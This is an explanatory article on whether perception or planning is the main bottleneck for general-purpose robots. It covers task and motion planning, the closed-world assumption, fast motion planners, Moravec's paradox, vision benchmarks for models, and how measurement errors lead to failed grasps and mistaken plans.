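# Perception versus planning as the bottleneck in general-purpose robotics

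## How a robot gets from sensor readings to a plan

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many different jobs in places nobody has set up for it. In *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025) aim for robots that can do anything a person can, such as household helpers, hospital aides and disaster relief workers. No robot meets that standard yet, and roboticists disagree about why. Many say the obstacle is perception, meaning everything that turns sensor readings, including touch, into an estimate of what is where, and that choosing what to do is easier. Others think choosing what to do is still hard, or blame the robot's sense of touch, its hardware or a shortage of training data. Still others deny that a robot needs an internal description of the world at all.

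A simple task illustrates the debate over perception and planning. Someone asks a robot in a kitchen to move a mug from a cluttered table to a cupboard. The mug is half behind a cereal box, and the cupboard door is shut.

A factory arm can move objects all day by repeating one motion that a person worked out in advance, because engineers bolt the arm down and build a fixture that holds each part in the same spot. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, a survey by Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), calls such places structured. In a home, according to the survey, the right actions vary enormously with the state of the surroundings. A robot that needs a bowl may first have to open cupboards and take other things out. The state is the set of facts about the world that matter for the task, such as where objects are, what shape they have and what touches what. A kitchen robot has to estimate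 the state each time, because no engineer has fixed it in advance as in a factory.

### From pixels to a list of facts

The oldest design for such a robot is a pipeline that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who opposed it, called "Sense Model Plan Act", according to the website CogSci Summaries. Its first famous example was Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI worked on from 1966 through 1972. The project's report, *Shakey the Robot*, says the machine had a limited ability to perceive and model its environment. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, call the combination of perceiving, planning and acting revolutionary for its time. Brooks's *Intelligence without reason* (1991) says that Shakey and its early successors worked in mostly static surroundings.

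In the kitchen, the robot's camera produces a colour picture of the table and a depth picture, in which each pixel holds a distance. Both are grids of numbers, and the robot must first divide them into objects such as the mug. *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a system for manufacturing robots, begins with a vision-language model, a neural network trained on both images and text. Given the picture and the instruction "Fetch the drink", it lists a few relevant categories, such as bottle, can, cup and table. A second network then marks the pixels that belong to each category, and the system discards the rest before doing any work in three dimensions. This saves a great deal of computation, but an object whose category is missing from the list never reaches the later stages.

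The robot next estimates the mug's position and shape. The camera captures only the near side, so the robot has to guess the far side. *Long-Horizon Manipulation of Unknown Objects via Task and Motion Planning* (Curtis, Fang et al., 2021) describes M0M, a complete working pipeline that handles objects it has no prior models of. In M0M, a neural network predicts the missing surface points. A simple geometric rule then projects the visible points down onto the table, on the reasoning that an object's base must be wide enough to hold up the part in view. The program wraps a surface around all these points and looks for two spots to grip, on roughly parallel faces and no further apart than the gripper can open.

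What comes out at the end is a short list of statements:

```
on(mug, table)
on(cereal_box, table)
closed(cupboard)
at(robot, table)
hand_empty
```

Such a list, together with the estimated positions and shapes behind it, is an explicit world model, which is an internal description made of objects, properties and relations. M0M uses an even simpler list, containing the arm's joint angles, the fact that the hand is empty, and one position for each cluster of points that the program treated as an object. The clusters have no names, and a separate detector runs only when the goal includes a colour or a category.

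### From facts to motion

A task planner takes this list, a goal such as in(mug, cupboard) and a description of every action available to the robot, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the list to the goal. These inputs are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which puts the general description of the actions in one part and the particular scene in another. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) treats the handover from perception to planning as a translation task. A model must turn a set of images and an instruction into the scene part, with its objects, starting facts and goal, and an ordinary solver then finds the plan.

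Each action carries preconditions, which are facts that must hold for the action to work, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, define picking up an object in a few lines. With the mug filled in, their definition comes to this:

```
pick(mug, table)
  preconditions:  hand_empty
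                  at(robot, table)
                  on(mug, table)
  effects:        holding(mug)    becomes true
                  hand_empty      becomes false
                  on(mug, table)  becomes false
```

The scheme goes back to STRIPS, a 1971 planner from the Shakey project. *ScheduleStream* (2025), a planner that coordinates several arms at once, still uses a closely related one.

Suppose that opening the cupboard also requires an empty hand, and that putting the mug inside requires an open door. A one-armed robot that grabs the mug first will arrive at the cupboard with no hand free to open it. The search uses the preconditions to find an order that works, without anyone having written it down: go to the cupboard, open it, return to the table, pick up the mug, go back, and put it in. The search space grows quickly. Garrett and colleagues describe a toy kitchen with one robot,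 a pizza, a book and four locations. Even this kitchen's five variables allow 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 600 different states.

The instruction "pick up the mug" doesn't specify how the arm should move, so a motion planner has to work that out. Seven joint angles fix the whole pose of a seven-joint arm, and roboticists call such a set of angles a configuration. The planner looks for a continuous, collision-free path from the present configuration to one in which the gripper surrounds the mug. The university lecture *Task planning and Motion planning* (Ke, 2025) shows why checking every configuration on a grid is infeasible. With M values per joint and n joints, there are Mⁿ configurations, so ten values for each of seven joints give ten million. Practical planners test a random sample instead.

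The order of actions depends on which motions are possible, so many systems plan actions and motions together, an approach called task and motion planning (TAMP). In an example from Garrett and colleagues, a robot has to put a pot on a stove burner. A plan based only on the list of facts would be to pick up the pot and put it down. But if a kettle is on the burner, there is no safe position for the pot, and the robot must move the kettle first. Similarly, the robot may have to move the cereal box before it can pick up the mug behind it.

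Finally, controllers turn the chosen path into motor commands. M0M sends joint positions to the arm. After closing the gripper, it measures how far the fingers closed to check whether they are holding anything. The robot then looks at the table again and makes a new plan.

### What the list leaves out

*PDDL-ART* (2026) describes the standard interface between perception and planning. The starting state marks every possible fact as true or false, with no option for "unknown", and the planner returns either a valid plan or a failure.

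No camera can fill in such a list completely, so planners rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the world model does not list as nonexistent or false. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), a tutorial, gives the logical version, in which any statement that cannot be shown to be true counts as false. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2021) explains the opposite convention, in which an unlisted statement is unknown.

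The closed-world assumption saves a planner from having to list false facts, which can far outnumber the true ones. Twenty objects allow 380 statements of the form on(x, y), but if each object rests on one other thing, at most twenty of them are true. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* makes the same point about large domains. It also describes a warehouse robot that may lift only boxes with nothing fragile inside. The assumption is risky for such a robot because a box whose contents nobody has listed is treated as containing nothing fragile. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) concludes that closed-world planners are not robust to unforeseen situations during execution. Xiao and colleagues relax the assumption by letting a language model propose entries such as "there may be a plate in the fridge". Their planner stores these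 as hypotheses, each with a condition that must hold before the robot can check it (here, the robot must be at the fridge with the door open).

A better camera would supply only some of the entries missing from the list, because in most robot tasks the sensors do not reveal the whole state. This condition is called partial observability. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez mention the back of an object seen from one side, the contents of a closed drawer, an object's mass and material, and everything in the next room. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) describes an oil container of unknown fullness, which a grasp from the side may tip over if it is nearly empty. The kitchen robot has the same problem if it cannot see whether the mug holds coffee.

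One response is to keep several possibilities open. A belief state is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, given everything sensed so far. For the dark shape behind the cereal box, it might assign 0.6 to the mug and 0.4 to a bowl. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains why a single best guess is not always enough, using the example of a robot lost in an office building. The robot's evidence places it in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it kept only its best guess, it would have no reason to go and read a sign on the wall to check which floor it was on. A robot can revise a belief state after each observation and plan with it, but this takes a lot of computation.

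Much planning research sets this difficulty aside. Garrett and colleagues limit their survey to problems in which the state is completely known, and Ke lists perfect perception among the assumptions of TAMP. *OntoPlan* (2026), a planner published in October, still starts from a fully observable scene described in symbols. M0M partly addresses the difficulty by acting on its single most likely estimate and looking again to correct mistakes. In one test, Curtis and colleagues asked it to put everything on a blue mat and hid two objects behind a tall box of crackers. The robot put the box in the middle of the mat, saw the other two objects, moved the box off and then found places for all three.

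### What would make one stage the bottleneck

The bottleneck is the part of a system whose improvement would increase task success the most. A part's running time is a poor indicator of whether it is the bottleneck. In five sets of trials with M0M, estimating the scene took 30 to 48 seconds per cycle and planning took 19 to 42 seconds. Planning was slower in two of the sets. The robot reached the goal in 24 of 25 trials, so neither delay reduced its success rate much.

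A rough model makes the definition testable. Let p₁ be the probability that perception delivers a state good enough for the task, p₂ the probability that the planner then finds a workable plan, and p₃ the probability that the arm then carries it out. If the robot gets one attempt and every stage has to succeed, then

success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

If perception were perfect, p₁ would be 1 and the success rate would rise from p₁ × p₂ × p₃ to p₂ × p₃. Perfecting any stage divides the success rate by that stage's probability in this way, so the stage with the lowest probability is the bottleneck. With made-up probabilities of 0.7 for perception, 0.9 for planning and 0.8 for execution, the robot puts the mug away in about 50% of attempts.

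| Stage made perfect | New success rate | Old rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 72% | 1.43 |
| Planning | 56% | 1.11 |
| Execution | 63% | 1.25 |

Perception is the bottleneck here, though a robot with perfect perception would still fail 28% of the time. In a simulator, researchers can measure the effect of perfect perception directly by giving the robot the true state, which the simulator stores exactly, and recording how much its success rate rises.

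The test is harder to apply to a robot without separate stages. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. It has no separate world model whose facts could be corrected and no separate planner to replace. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, who favour separate modules, acknowledge that learned policies mapping sensor readings to movements have beaten more heavily engineered methods at walking and dexterous handling. But they doubt that such policies will scale to general-purpose behaviour without more structure.

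Even in a pipeline, the formula holds only when the stages don't affect one another, and often they do. Allowing a second attempt is enough to change the result. If the robot in the table may try twice, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds 75% of the time, and perfect perception raises that to 92%. This is a 1.22-fold gain, compared with 1.43-fold for a single attempt. M0M benefits from such retries. After its first grasp of a mustard bottle failed, it looked again, replanned and succeeded.

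Better perception can also make planning harder, because robots tend to miss objects in cluttered scenes, where finding a plan is also difficult. If p₂ falls from 0.9 to 0.75 once the robot sees everything, perfect perception yields a 60% chance of success on a single attempt, instead of the 72% predicted by the formula. Planning also affects perception. M0M's planner, for example, decides which objects warrant computationally demanding estimates of grasps or properties.

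The one trial M0M failed involved all of the stages. As the robot lifted the cracker box, the box twisted and knocked a tennis ball, which had been out of the camera's view, to the far end of the table. The robot looked again and correctly identified all three objects, but the ball was now beyond the arm's reach, and the planner ran out of time without finding a plan.

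## The case that perception is the limit

Roboticists who regard perception as the bottleneck argue that sensor readings leave much of the state undetermined, whereas a planner with the right state usually finds a plan in a fraction of a second. They also note that a robot could plan by about 1970, but only in rooms that people had arranged to be easy for it to see. They would attribute M0M's one failed trial to perception because the camera missed the tennis ball before the box hit it, although a log would show a planning failure because the planner ran out of time.

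### Why an image does not determine a scene

A camera flattens the world. In the standard pinhole model, a point X metres to the side of the camera's axis, Y metres above it and Z metres in front lands on the image at

x = f × X / Z and y = f × Y / Z,

where f is the focal length. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves x and y unchanged. A 10 cm mug at one metre therefore has the same outline in the picture as a 20 cm mug of the same shape at two metres. The robot can't recover the size from that picture alone. It needs other knowledge, such as how tall mugs usually are.

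A second camera removes this ambiguity in principle. The same point appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the robot can calculate its depth from the shift d using Z = f × B / d, where f is the focal length and B is the distance between the cameras. In practice, a small error Δd in matching the two images produces a depth error of roughly Z² × Δd / (f × B), which grows with the square of the distance. With a focal length of 600 pixels and cameras 5 cm apart, an error of half a pixel puts the mug's estimated depth off by 1.7 cm at one metre and 6.7 cm at two.

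The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says in the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet* that even a stereo camera doesn't let a robot build a map of where everything is. He adds that a small error in position may send the robot's hand into a wine glass.

The wine glass is also hard for depth cameras to measure. David Chen's *Why robots still struggle to see the real world* (2026) describes where each of the main kinds fails. Stereo cameras need texture to match between views, so they fail on blank or repetitive surfaces. Structured-light cameras project a known pattern and measure how it deforms, while time-of-flight cameras measure how far infrared light has travelled before it returns. Both can misjudge the distance to transparent and shiny objects. Light can pass through a clear glass and return from the table behind it, so that the camera records the distance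 to the table. Light that bounces between polished surfaces travels further, which makes the object appear too far away. Chen considers a depth map that is "confident but wrong" more dangerous than a visible failure. A planner can at least treat a hole in the map as unknown space.

Even a perfect depth camera would measure only the visible surfaces. Many objects could look the same as the mug from the front, some with a handle at the back and some without, so M0M's neural network can only estimate the far side from the shapes in its training data.

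Other facts, such as an object's mass or the contents of a closed carton, can't be seen in the image. Goldberg's example is friction. If you push a pencil across a table with one fingertip, it slides a little and then swings away from the finger. Which way it swings depends on microscopic contacts underneath it that nobody can see. He says no better sensor or physics model will ever make the motion predictable. Instead of predicting it, people curl their fingers around the pencil so that it can't get away, a technique roboticists call caging.

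The pencil example fits poorly with the view that perception is the limit. If no sensor can supply the missing fact, better perception won't help, and the robot needs an action that works without that fact. The geometry shows that a robot must bring a great deal of knowledge about ordinary objects to every picture, which a planner that already has the state doesn't need. But it doesn't make seeing hopeless, since, as Goldberg notes, a person can clear a table with one eye shut.

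### How fast planners work when the state is known

The claim that planning is easy rests mostly on motion planners, which have become very fast. *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) reports that typical sampling-based planners took between hundreds of milliseconds and dozens of seconds on realistic problems, and spent most of that time checking whether the arm would hit something along a proposed motion.

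Their own planner, VAMP, approximates the arm with spheres and uses the ability of ordinary processors to do the same arithmetic on several numbers at once. If the processor handles eight at a time, VAMP checks eight points spread along the whole motion, then the eight points next to those, and so on. Neighbouring points tend to be either all clear or all blocked, so this finds a collision sooner than checking the first eight points together would, and the planner can then discard the motion.

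Thomason and colleagues tested VAMP on MotionBenchMaker, a public collection of problems such as reaching under a table, into a bookshelf or into a cage. On one core of a desktop processor, VAMP took a median of 0.04 milliseconds to solve a problem for a seven-joint arm. MoveIt, a widely used planner, took a median of 16.6 milliseconds.

A second family of planners, which began with cuRobo in 2023, runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and refines many candidate motions in parallel. *cuRoboV2* (2026) added limits on what the motors can deliver. *cuRoboV2-Fast* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) cut the planning time again in November.

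| Planner | Hardware | Problems | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAMP, Thomason and colleagues | One desktop CPU core | 7-joint arm, tables, shelves, box and cage | 0.04 ms (median) |
| VAMP, Thomason and colleagues | One desktop CPU core | 14-joint robot with two arms, bookshelves | 2.3 ms (median) |
| *cuRoboV2* | RTX 4090 GPU | Timing run with motor limits | 42 ms |
| cuRoboV2-Fast, Sundaralingam and colleagues | RTX 5090 GPU | 7-joint arm carrying 3 kg | 4.4 ms (mean) |
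| cuRoboV2-Fast, Sundaralingam and colleagues | Jetson AGX Orin, a small onboard computer | 7-joint arm carrying 3 kg | 26 ms (mean) |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because VAMP finds a path without working out how fast the motors can follow it. Sundaralingam and colleagues also ran several planners on the same 2,575 problems, with coarse collision checks. VAMP took 0.06 milliseconds on average and pRRTC, a GPU planner from 2025, took 0.45. Both solved more than 99% of the problems. *Multi-Robot Motions in Milliseconds* (2026) extends VAMP's method to several robots moving at once.

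Such speeds matter because a task and motion planner may have to test many motions before it chooses an order of actions. A thousand calls to MoveIt, at its average of 23.5 milliseconds for the seven-joint arm, would take 23.5 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for VAMP. M0M, which spent tens of seconds planning in each cycle, dates from 2021, before either family existed. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) describes the change as a challenge to the old view that motion planning requires a lot of computation, and uses fast motion plans to guide planning when the state is uncertain.

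Planning now takes very little time on a real robot arm. Sundaralingam and colleagues had a robot clear tables and pick objects from bins. Over 53 completed sequences, the average cycle lasted 5.93 seconds, including 3.75 seconds of arm motion, 1.53 of gripper operation and 0.06 of planning. The researchers conclude that planning is "no longer a bottleneck" in this deployment. That conclusion is only about time, and averages over completed sequences don't show how often the robot failed or why. The researchers name contact, rather than perception, as the main remaining bottleneck. By contact they mean getting a reliable grasp and handling objects successfully.

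These planners still fail on many harder problems. *MoMa-NMP* (2026) tested several planners on robots that have an arm on a moving base and must plan across a whole scene. The test used 3,840 problems from 120 computer-generated scenes, with a limit of 12 seconds per problem. cuRobo solved 28.4% of them, and RRTConnect, a standard sampling planner, solved 48.9%. Some of the problems may have had no solution, but the planners had the exact geometry of every scene, so misperception can't explain the failures. Motion planning is also intractable in the worst case. The speed argument is therefore strong for an arm at a table or shelf, but much weaker for a robot moving around a house.

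### Shakey's rooms and Moravec's paradox

Shakey carried a television camera, range finders and bump detectors. Its builders prepared a few rooms for it, joined by corridors and stocked with large, plain blocks that its vision program could pick out. In a typical mission, an operator typed "push the block off the platform". Without being told to use a ramp, Shakey looked around, found one, pushed it to the platform, rolled up it and pushed the block off.

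The project's planning work has lasted well. Besides STRIPS, it produced A*, which is still a standard method for finding routes. Shakey's vision, by contrast, depended on the prepared rooms. People who blame perception take this contrast as early evidence, but the rooms also made planning easy. They held few objects, almost nothing moved on its own, and the robot had few actions to choose from. Brooks concluded instead that researchers who give a program such a simplified description of the world have already done the hard part themselves.

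In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec generalized this experience into what is now called Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that matching a one-year-old at perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He attributed the difference to evolution. Sensing and movement have evolved for about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has refined the older skills so much that they work without conscious effort and feel simple, while a newer skill such as arithmetic feels hard only because people are bad at it. An engineer who tries to copy the older skills has to reproduce all that refinement.

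The main objection to Moravec's paradox is that the pattern may come from what researchers choose to study. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says the paradox describes which problems the AI community finds worth working on, not which problems will be hard. Researchers have little reason to write about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or that neither can do. If they concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, that difference will look like a general rule.

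Goldberg accepts the paradox but answered "yes and no" when 80,000 Hours asked him about the evolutionary explanation in its interview. He prefers an explanation based on the number of dimensions. Describing an object's position and orientation takes six numbers, and adding a hand with fingers brings the total to perhaps twenty. The number of possible configurations grows exponentially with that total. A sentence, by comparison, is a one-dimensional string drawn from about 20,000 common words. But that vocabulary still allows about 10⁸⁶ twenty-word strings, so the dimension count doesn't settle the matter by itself. Goldberg's argument also depends on data, which the internet has in bulk for language but not for robot movement.

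Moravec's paradox only partly supports the perception thesis. Moravec classed both perception and mobility as hard, which gives a reason to think that ordering actions is the easy part, but no reason to think that seeing is harder than moving. The claim that mobility is hard has also become less convincing. In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, Goldberg describes four-legged robots that cross rubble, jump and get up after falling down stairs, and he credits better motors, control methods and learning. Walking is a very old skill in evolutionary terms, yet engineers copied it before they could build a robot that clears a table.

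### Who makes the case now

Goldberg supports the thesis only in part. He says that "the perception and the control are both problems", and adds physics as a third, meaning effects that no model predicts, as with the pencil. He stresses perception most when discussing surgery, where blood hides the organs and everything in view bends and shifts as the instruments touch it.

Brown University's *Most Robots Can’t Pick up Most Objects Most of the Time*, a short post from Stefanie Tellex's robotics group, lists reasons for the failure in its title. The robot may be switched off, or the object may be out of reach or may not fit in the gripper. The remaining reasons all concern perception. The robot may have no sensor, the sensor may point elsewhere, or the object may be transparent or reflective. Even when the object is in view, the robot may lack software that can locate it accurately enough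 to grasp. The post doesn't report how often each problem occurs, so the number of perception problems on the list is weak evidence that perception is the main limit. The group's remedy also covers planning and hardware. The group wants one integrated system for perceiving, planning and moving, which plans with belief states and learned models of objects and runs on a sturdy robot with a versatile hand.

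The bluntest version of this case comes from Chen, vice president of engineering at the depth-camera maker Orbbec. He writes that an apparent planning or manipulation failure "may begin with sensing, calibration, or poor confidence estimation", but gives no figures for how often this happens. A company like his gains if customers trace their robots' failures to the sensors. His account of how particular surfaces cause particular cameras to fail is more useful, because anyone with a depth camera can check it, for example by pointing the camera at a drinking glass. He also concedes that no type of sensor is best for everything.

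### What machine vision can do in late 2026

Robots can now use ready-made neural networks for most perception tasks. Promptable segmentation, used in the VLM-DEWM system, marks the pixels of any object a user names. Other networks estimate depth or an object's pose (its position and orientation), and some produce a complete three-dimensional shape from a single picture.

Perception works well for solid, opaque objects on a table. M0M succeeded in nearly all its trials with neural networks from 2021. In the table-clearing trials, Sundaralingam and colleagues used a stereo-camera system that supplied depth, detected objects and masked out the robot's own arm. The software used this output to build two maps of surfaces, one on a 5 mm grid for choosing grasps and one on a 20 mm grid for avoiding collisions. Perception, grasp selection and planning all ran on one GPU.

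Better networks don't remove the ambiguities of a single view. Orbbec's Chen agrees that AI can clean up a noisy depth map, fill its gaps and estimate poses, but the robot still needs depths that are correct enough to act on. Any depth filled in where the camera measured nothing is a guess, and so is the back of an object reconstructed from one picture. Chen lists black rubber, glossy packaging, clear film and sunlit doorways among the things that go unnoticed in the laboratory and cause failures on site.

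Vision-language models, which name objects and interpret whole scenes for many robots, are accurate on average but still make elementary mistakes. The best evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, in which Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find simple. More than half are about images, such as one that asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers scored 18 models on single tries and on a stricter measure, the chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers.

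The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Among the top nine, scores on that measure ranged from 83% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, and from 62% to 90% on vision. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors.

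A robot's plan depends on many facts at once, so small error rates add up. If each of ten facts had an independent 97% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 74% of the time.

Longer reasoning did little to improve the models' vision scores. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics but only 3.1 on vision. This is good evidence that perception can be a separate limit in these models.

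However, the 73% figure was likely to be high from the start, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 58% of the final questions included an image. One of the 18 models also assigned the causes. A second AI judge agreed with it on 84% of cases and put the visual share at 72%. People working alone correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one per group, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

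The exam also comes close to measuring Moravec's paradox. Across 19 types of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. Narayanan's objection applies almost literally, because the researchers picked questions for this mismatch between people and models.

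Other benchmarks from the second half of 2026 also point to perception, but they differ on how large the problem is. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributes 53% to visual perception, 41% to latent inference (working out what a picture implies but doesn't show) and 5% to abstract reasoning. Some of the latent inference failures would count as perception failures in a robot, which has to estimate hidden quantities as part of the state. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of reconstructing spatial arrangements, misreading the image was the largest category of error, ahead of faulty reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) finds consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily.

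None of these tests involves a robot. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) connects seeing to acting in simulated homes. It first tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about direction, distance and size, on which guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 82.1% on questions about one view and 74.4% on questions that required combining several. No open-weight model scored above 55% on either type.

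The researchers then trained a VLA on 14 household tasks in which the instruction picks out one object by its position or size, such as the second tool from the left. The robot completed the task in 27.9% of episodes when the objects were in arrangements it had not seen. In a second test, the researchers kept an arrangement from training but asked for a different object. The robot completed only 10.0% of these episodes, and in 70.0% it reached for the wrong object, often the one it had learned to reach for in that scene.

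To find out how much of this was a failure to identify the target, they trained another version that also received a camera image with a dot on the correct object. The simulator placed the dot, so it was always right.

| Test | Completed without the dot | Completed with the dot |
|---|---|---|
| New arrangement | 27.9% | 44.8% |
| Familiar arrangement, different object | 10.0% | 24.9% |

Marking the target with a dot raised success 1.6-fold in the first test and 2.5-fold in the second. These gains support the perception thesis, although the dot also spares the robot from having to interpret the instruction. More than half the episodes still failed in both tests. In the second, the robot committed to a wrong object 43.9% of the time even though the right one was marked, which seems to reflect a habit from training more than poor perception.

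A comparison in the same benchmark counts against perception as the only limit. Chen and colleagues also tested coding agents, which are language models that control a robot by writing and running programs, and gave them all the same perception tools and movement commands. Programs by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 completed 51.4% of the episodes in new arrangements, while programs by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, completed 5.1%. The stronger model may have made better use of the perception tools, for instance by checking their output. But Fable 5.1's programs still went for the wrong object in 23.5% of episodes.

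## How plans fail when the robot's picture of the world is wrong

A robot can execute a good plan and still reach for the wrong tool if its picture of the scene is wrong. An observer sees a bad decision, and the trial log may record one, even though the planner correctly handled the facts it received. The error can start with a slightly inaccurate measurement, a false fact in the world model, or a false assumption behind the planner's rules.

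### A few millimetres of error

Suppose the kitchen robot's gripper opens to 85 mm and the mug is 65 mm wide. With the gripper centred on the mug, each finger has 10 mm to spare. If the robot's estimate of the mug's position is off by more than 10 mm in the direction the fingers close, one finger comes down on the rim.

The error differs from one look to the next. Suppose it follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. For a clearance of c on each side, the chance of a successful grasp is

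P(−c < error < c) = erf(c / (σ√2)),

where erf is the error function, which most spreadsheets can calculate. If σ is 5 mm, the clearance equals two standard deviations, and the grasp succeeds about 95% of the time. A robot that has to put away ten mugs needs ten successes in a row, and 0.9545¹⁰ is only 63%.

| Error in the mug's position | One grasp | Ten in a row | Ten in a row, with one retry allowed for each |
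|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 5 mm | 95% | 63% | 98% |
| σ = 5 mm, plus a constant offset of 5 mm | 84% | 17% | 77% |
| σ = 10 mm | 68% | 2% | 35% |

The same correct plan is used in every row, but the robot usually finishes the job when σ is 5 mm and almost never does when σ is 10 mm. Someone who watched both the single grasps and the ten-mug trials might wrongly conclude that the robot can handle short tasks but can't plan long ones.

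The retry column is based on two assumptions, that a missed grasp leaves the mug where it was and that the error in a second look is independent of the first. The errors are not independent if they share a constant offset, which can come from a camera that sits at a slightly different angle from the one recorded in the software. If the offset is much larger than the clearance, nearly every retry misses in the same way. A planner that allows for measurement error might have the robot look again from closer up before grasping.

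In the earlier stereo camera example, a half-pixel mismatch put the mug's depth off by 17 mm at a distance of one metre. That error exceeds even a generous clearance of 10 mm, and many jobs are far tighter. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm put blocks into a children's shape sorter with about 1 mm of clearance per side. With σ at 5 mm, a square block at the correct angle would line up with its hole in one direction 16% of the time, and in both directions 2.5% of the time. The researchers therefore told the robot to use touch as well, by lowering the block and treating a descent without resistance as the sign that block and hole were aligned.

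### A false entry in the world model

Small measurement errors can also put false statements into the robot's world model. Suppose the robot looks at one mug from two positions and treats any two sightings more than 20 mm apart as separate mugs. If each sighting has an error with σ = 10 mm, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 10 = 14 mm, and the robot counts the mug twice 16% of the time. With σ = 5 mm, this falls to 0.5%. If the goal is to put every mug away, the planner adds steps for the second mug, and the robot tries to pick up a mug that isn't there.

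Other entries go out of date. In a planner of the STRIPS type, an action changes only the facts listed among its effects. If a person takes the mug while the robot is opening the cupboard, on(mug, table) remains in the list, because the listed effects of opening a cupboard don't include moving the mug. The entry stays until the robot looks again and its software detects that the mug is gone. Keeping a world model accurate over time is an old problem in robotics. The software has to separate the objects in each image and match each one to the same object in the next.

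A robot can also mistake several objects for one. Microsoft's *GroundedPlanBench* tests whether vision-language models can choose a robot's actions and mark where in the image each should happen. It contains 1,009 tasks based on 308 scenes from recordings of real robots. In one task, the robot must put four napkins on a couch. The researchers tried a common design in which one model writes the plan in ordinary language and a second model finds the place each phrase refers to. The planning model, Qwen3-VL-4B, wrote "napkin on the table" for all four napkins, and the second model picked the same napkin every time. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, wrote more specific phrases such as "top-left napkin", but the second model still chose a single napkin for every grasp.

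The actions in that plan were in the right order, but the two models mixed up the napkins because they communicated only in phrases. An explicit world model would avoid this mistake by giving each napkin its own name and position. Microsoft and its university partners instead trained one model to choose the actions and locations together, which improved both. Long tasks and vague instructions remained difficult for all the models they tested.

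The shape-sorter experiment shows what can happen after a robot misidentifies something. A coding agent based on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight vision-language model, controlled an arm with a camera on its wrist. The researchers gave the agent written instructions for one example of each game, such as putting a red cylinder into the round hole, and then asked it to perform variations. The agent completed 30 of 45 trials without help.

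In one trial, the agent had to put a blue cube into the square hole, but it labelled the rectangular opening as the square one. Its next actions would have made sense if the label had been right. It tried to insert the cube there, and when the cube didn't fit, it kept trying with more force until the arm triggered a protective stop. It measured the clearance in nine different ways over the trial but never checked whether it had the right hole. In another trial, it mistook the square hole for the rectangular one, and that attempt also ended in a protective stop.

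Talwar and colleagues list the cube trial under two headings, as a misreading of the scene and as a failure to question a faulty assumption. Both fit, because the agent misread the scene, took the cube to the wrong hole, and kept trying that hole without reconsidering its label. The jams were evidence against the label. Suppose the agent had begun 95% sure of its label, and that a cube jams half the time at the right hole and every time at the wrong one. Each jam then doubles the odds that the hole is wrong. The probability of a wrong hole rises from 5% to 63% after five jams and 96% after nine. These numbers are made up, but a robot could use failed actions in this way to correct its world model.

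The agent often corrected itself. It recovered from a faulty assumption in 10 of its 30 successful trials and failed to recover in four other trials, a recovery rate of about 70%. In one of the four failures, it spent forty minutes varying either the position of a triangular prism or the angle of the wrist, but never both together, so it didn't find the combination that would fit. The search was poor, but a robot that knew the exact position and angle of the hole wouldn't have needed to search.

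The researchers also asked the agent to repeat 17 successful trials with the objects in new places, and it took about half as long the second time. It already knew which hole matched, how tall the objects were and which wrist angle worked, and it spent its remaining effort finding the objects again. Much of the first attempt apparently went into learning these facts. However, the agent also kept the programs it had written, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the programs from the benefit of the facts.

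These trials are better evidence of how failures unfold than of how common they are. The agent had no trained vision network apart from the language model itself. It relied on a simple detector of coloured blobs and vision programs it wrote as it went along. Talwar and colleagues think better vision software could prevent many of the misreadings, but that the agent failed to question its assumptions mostly because of the model.

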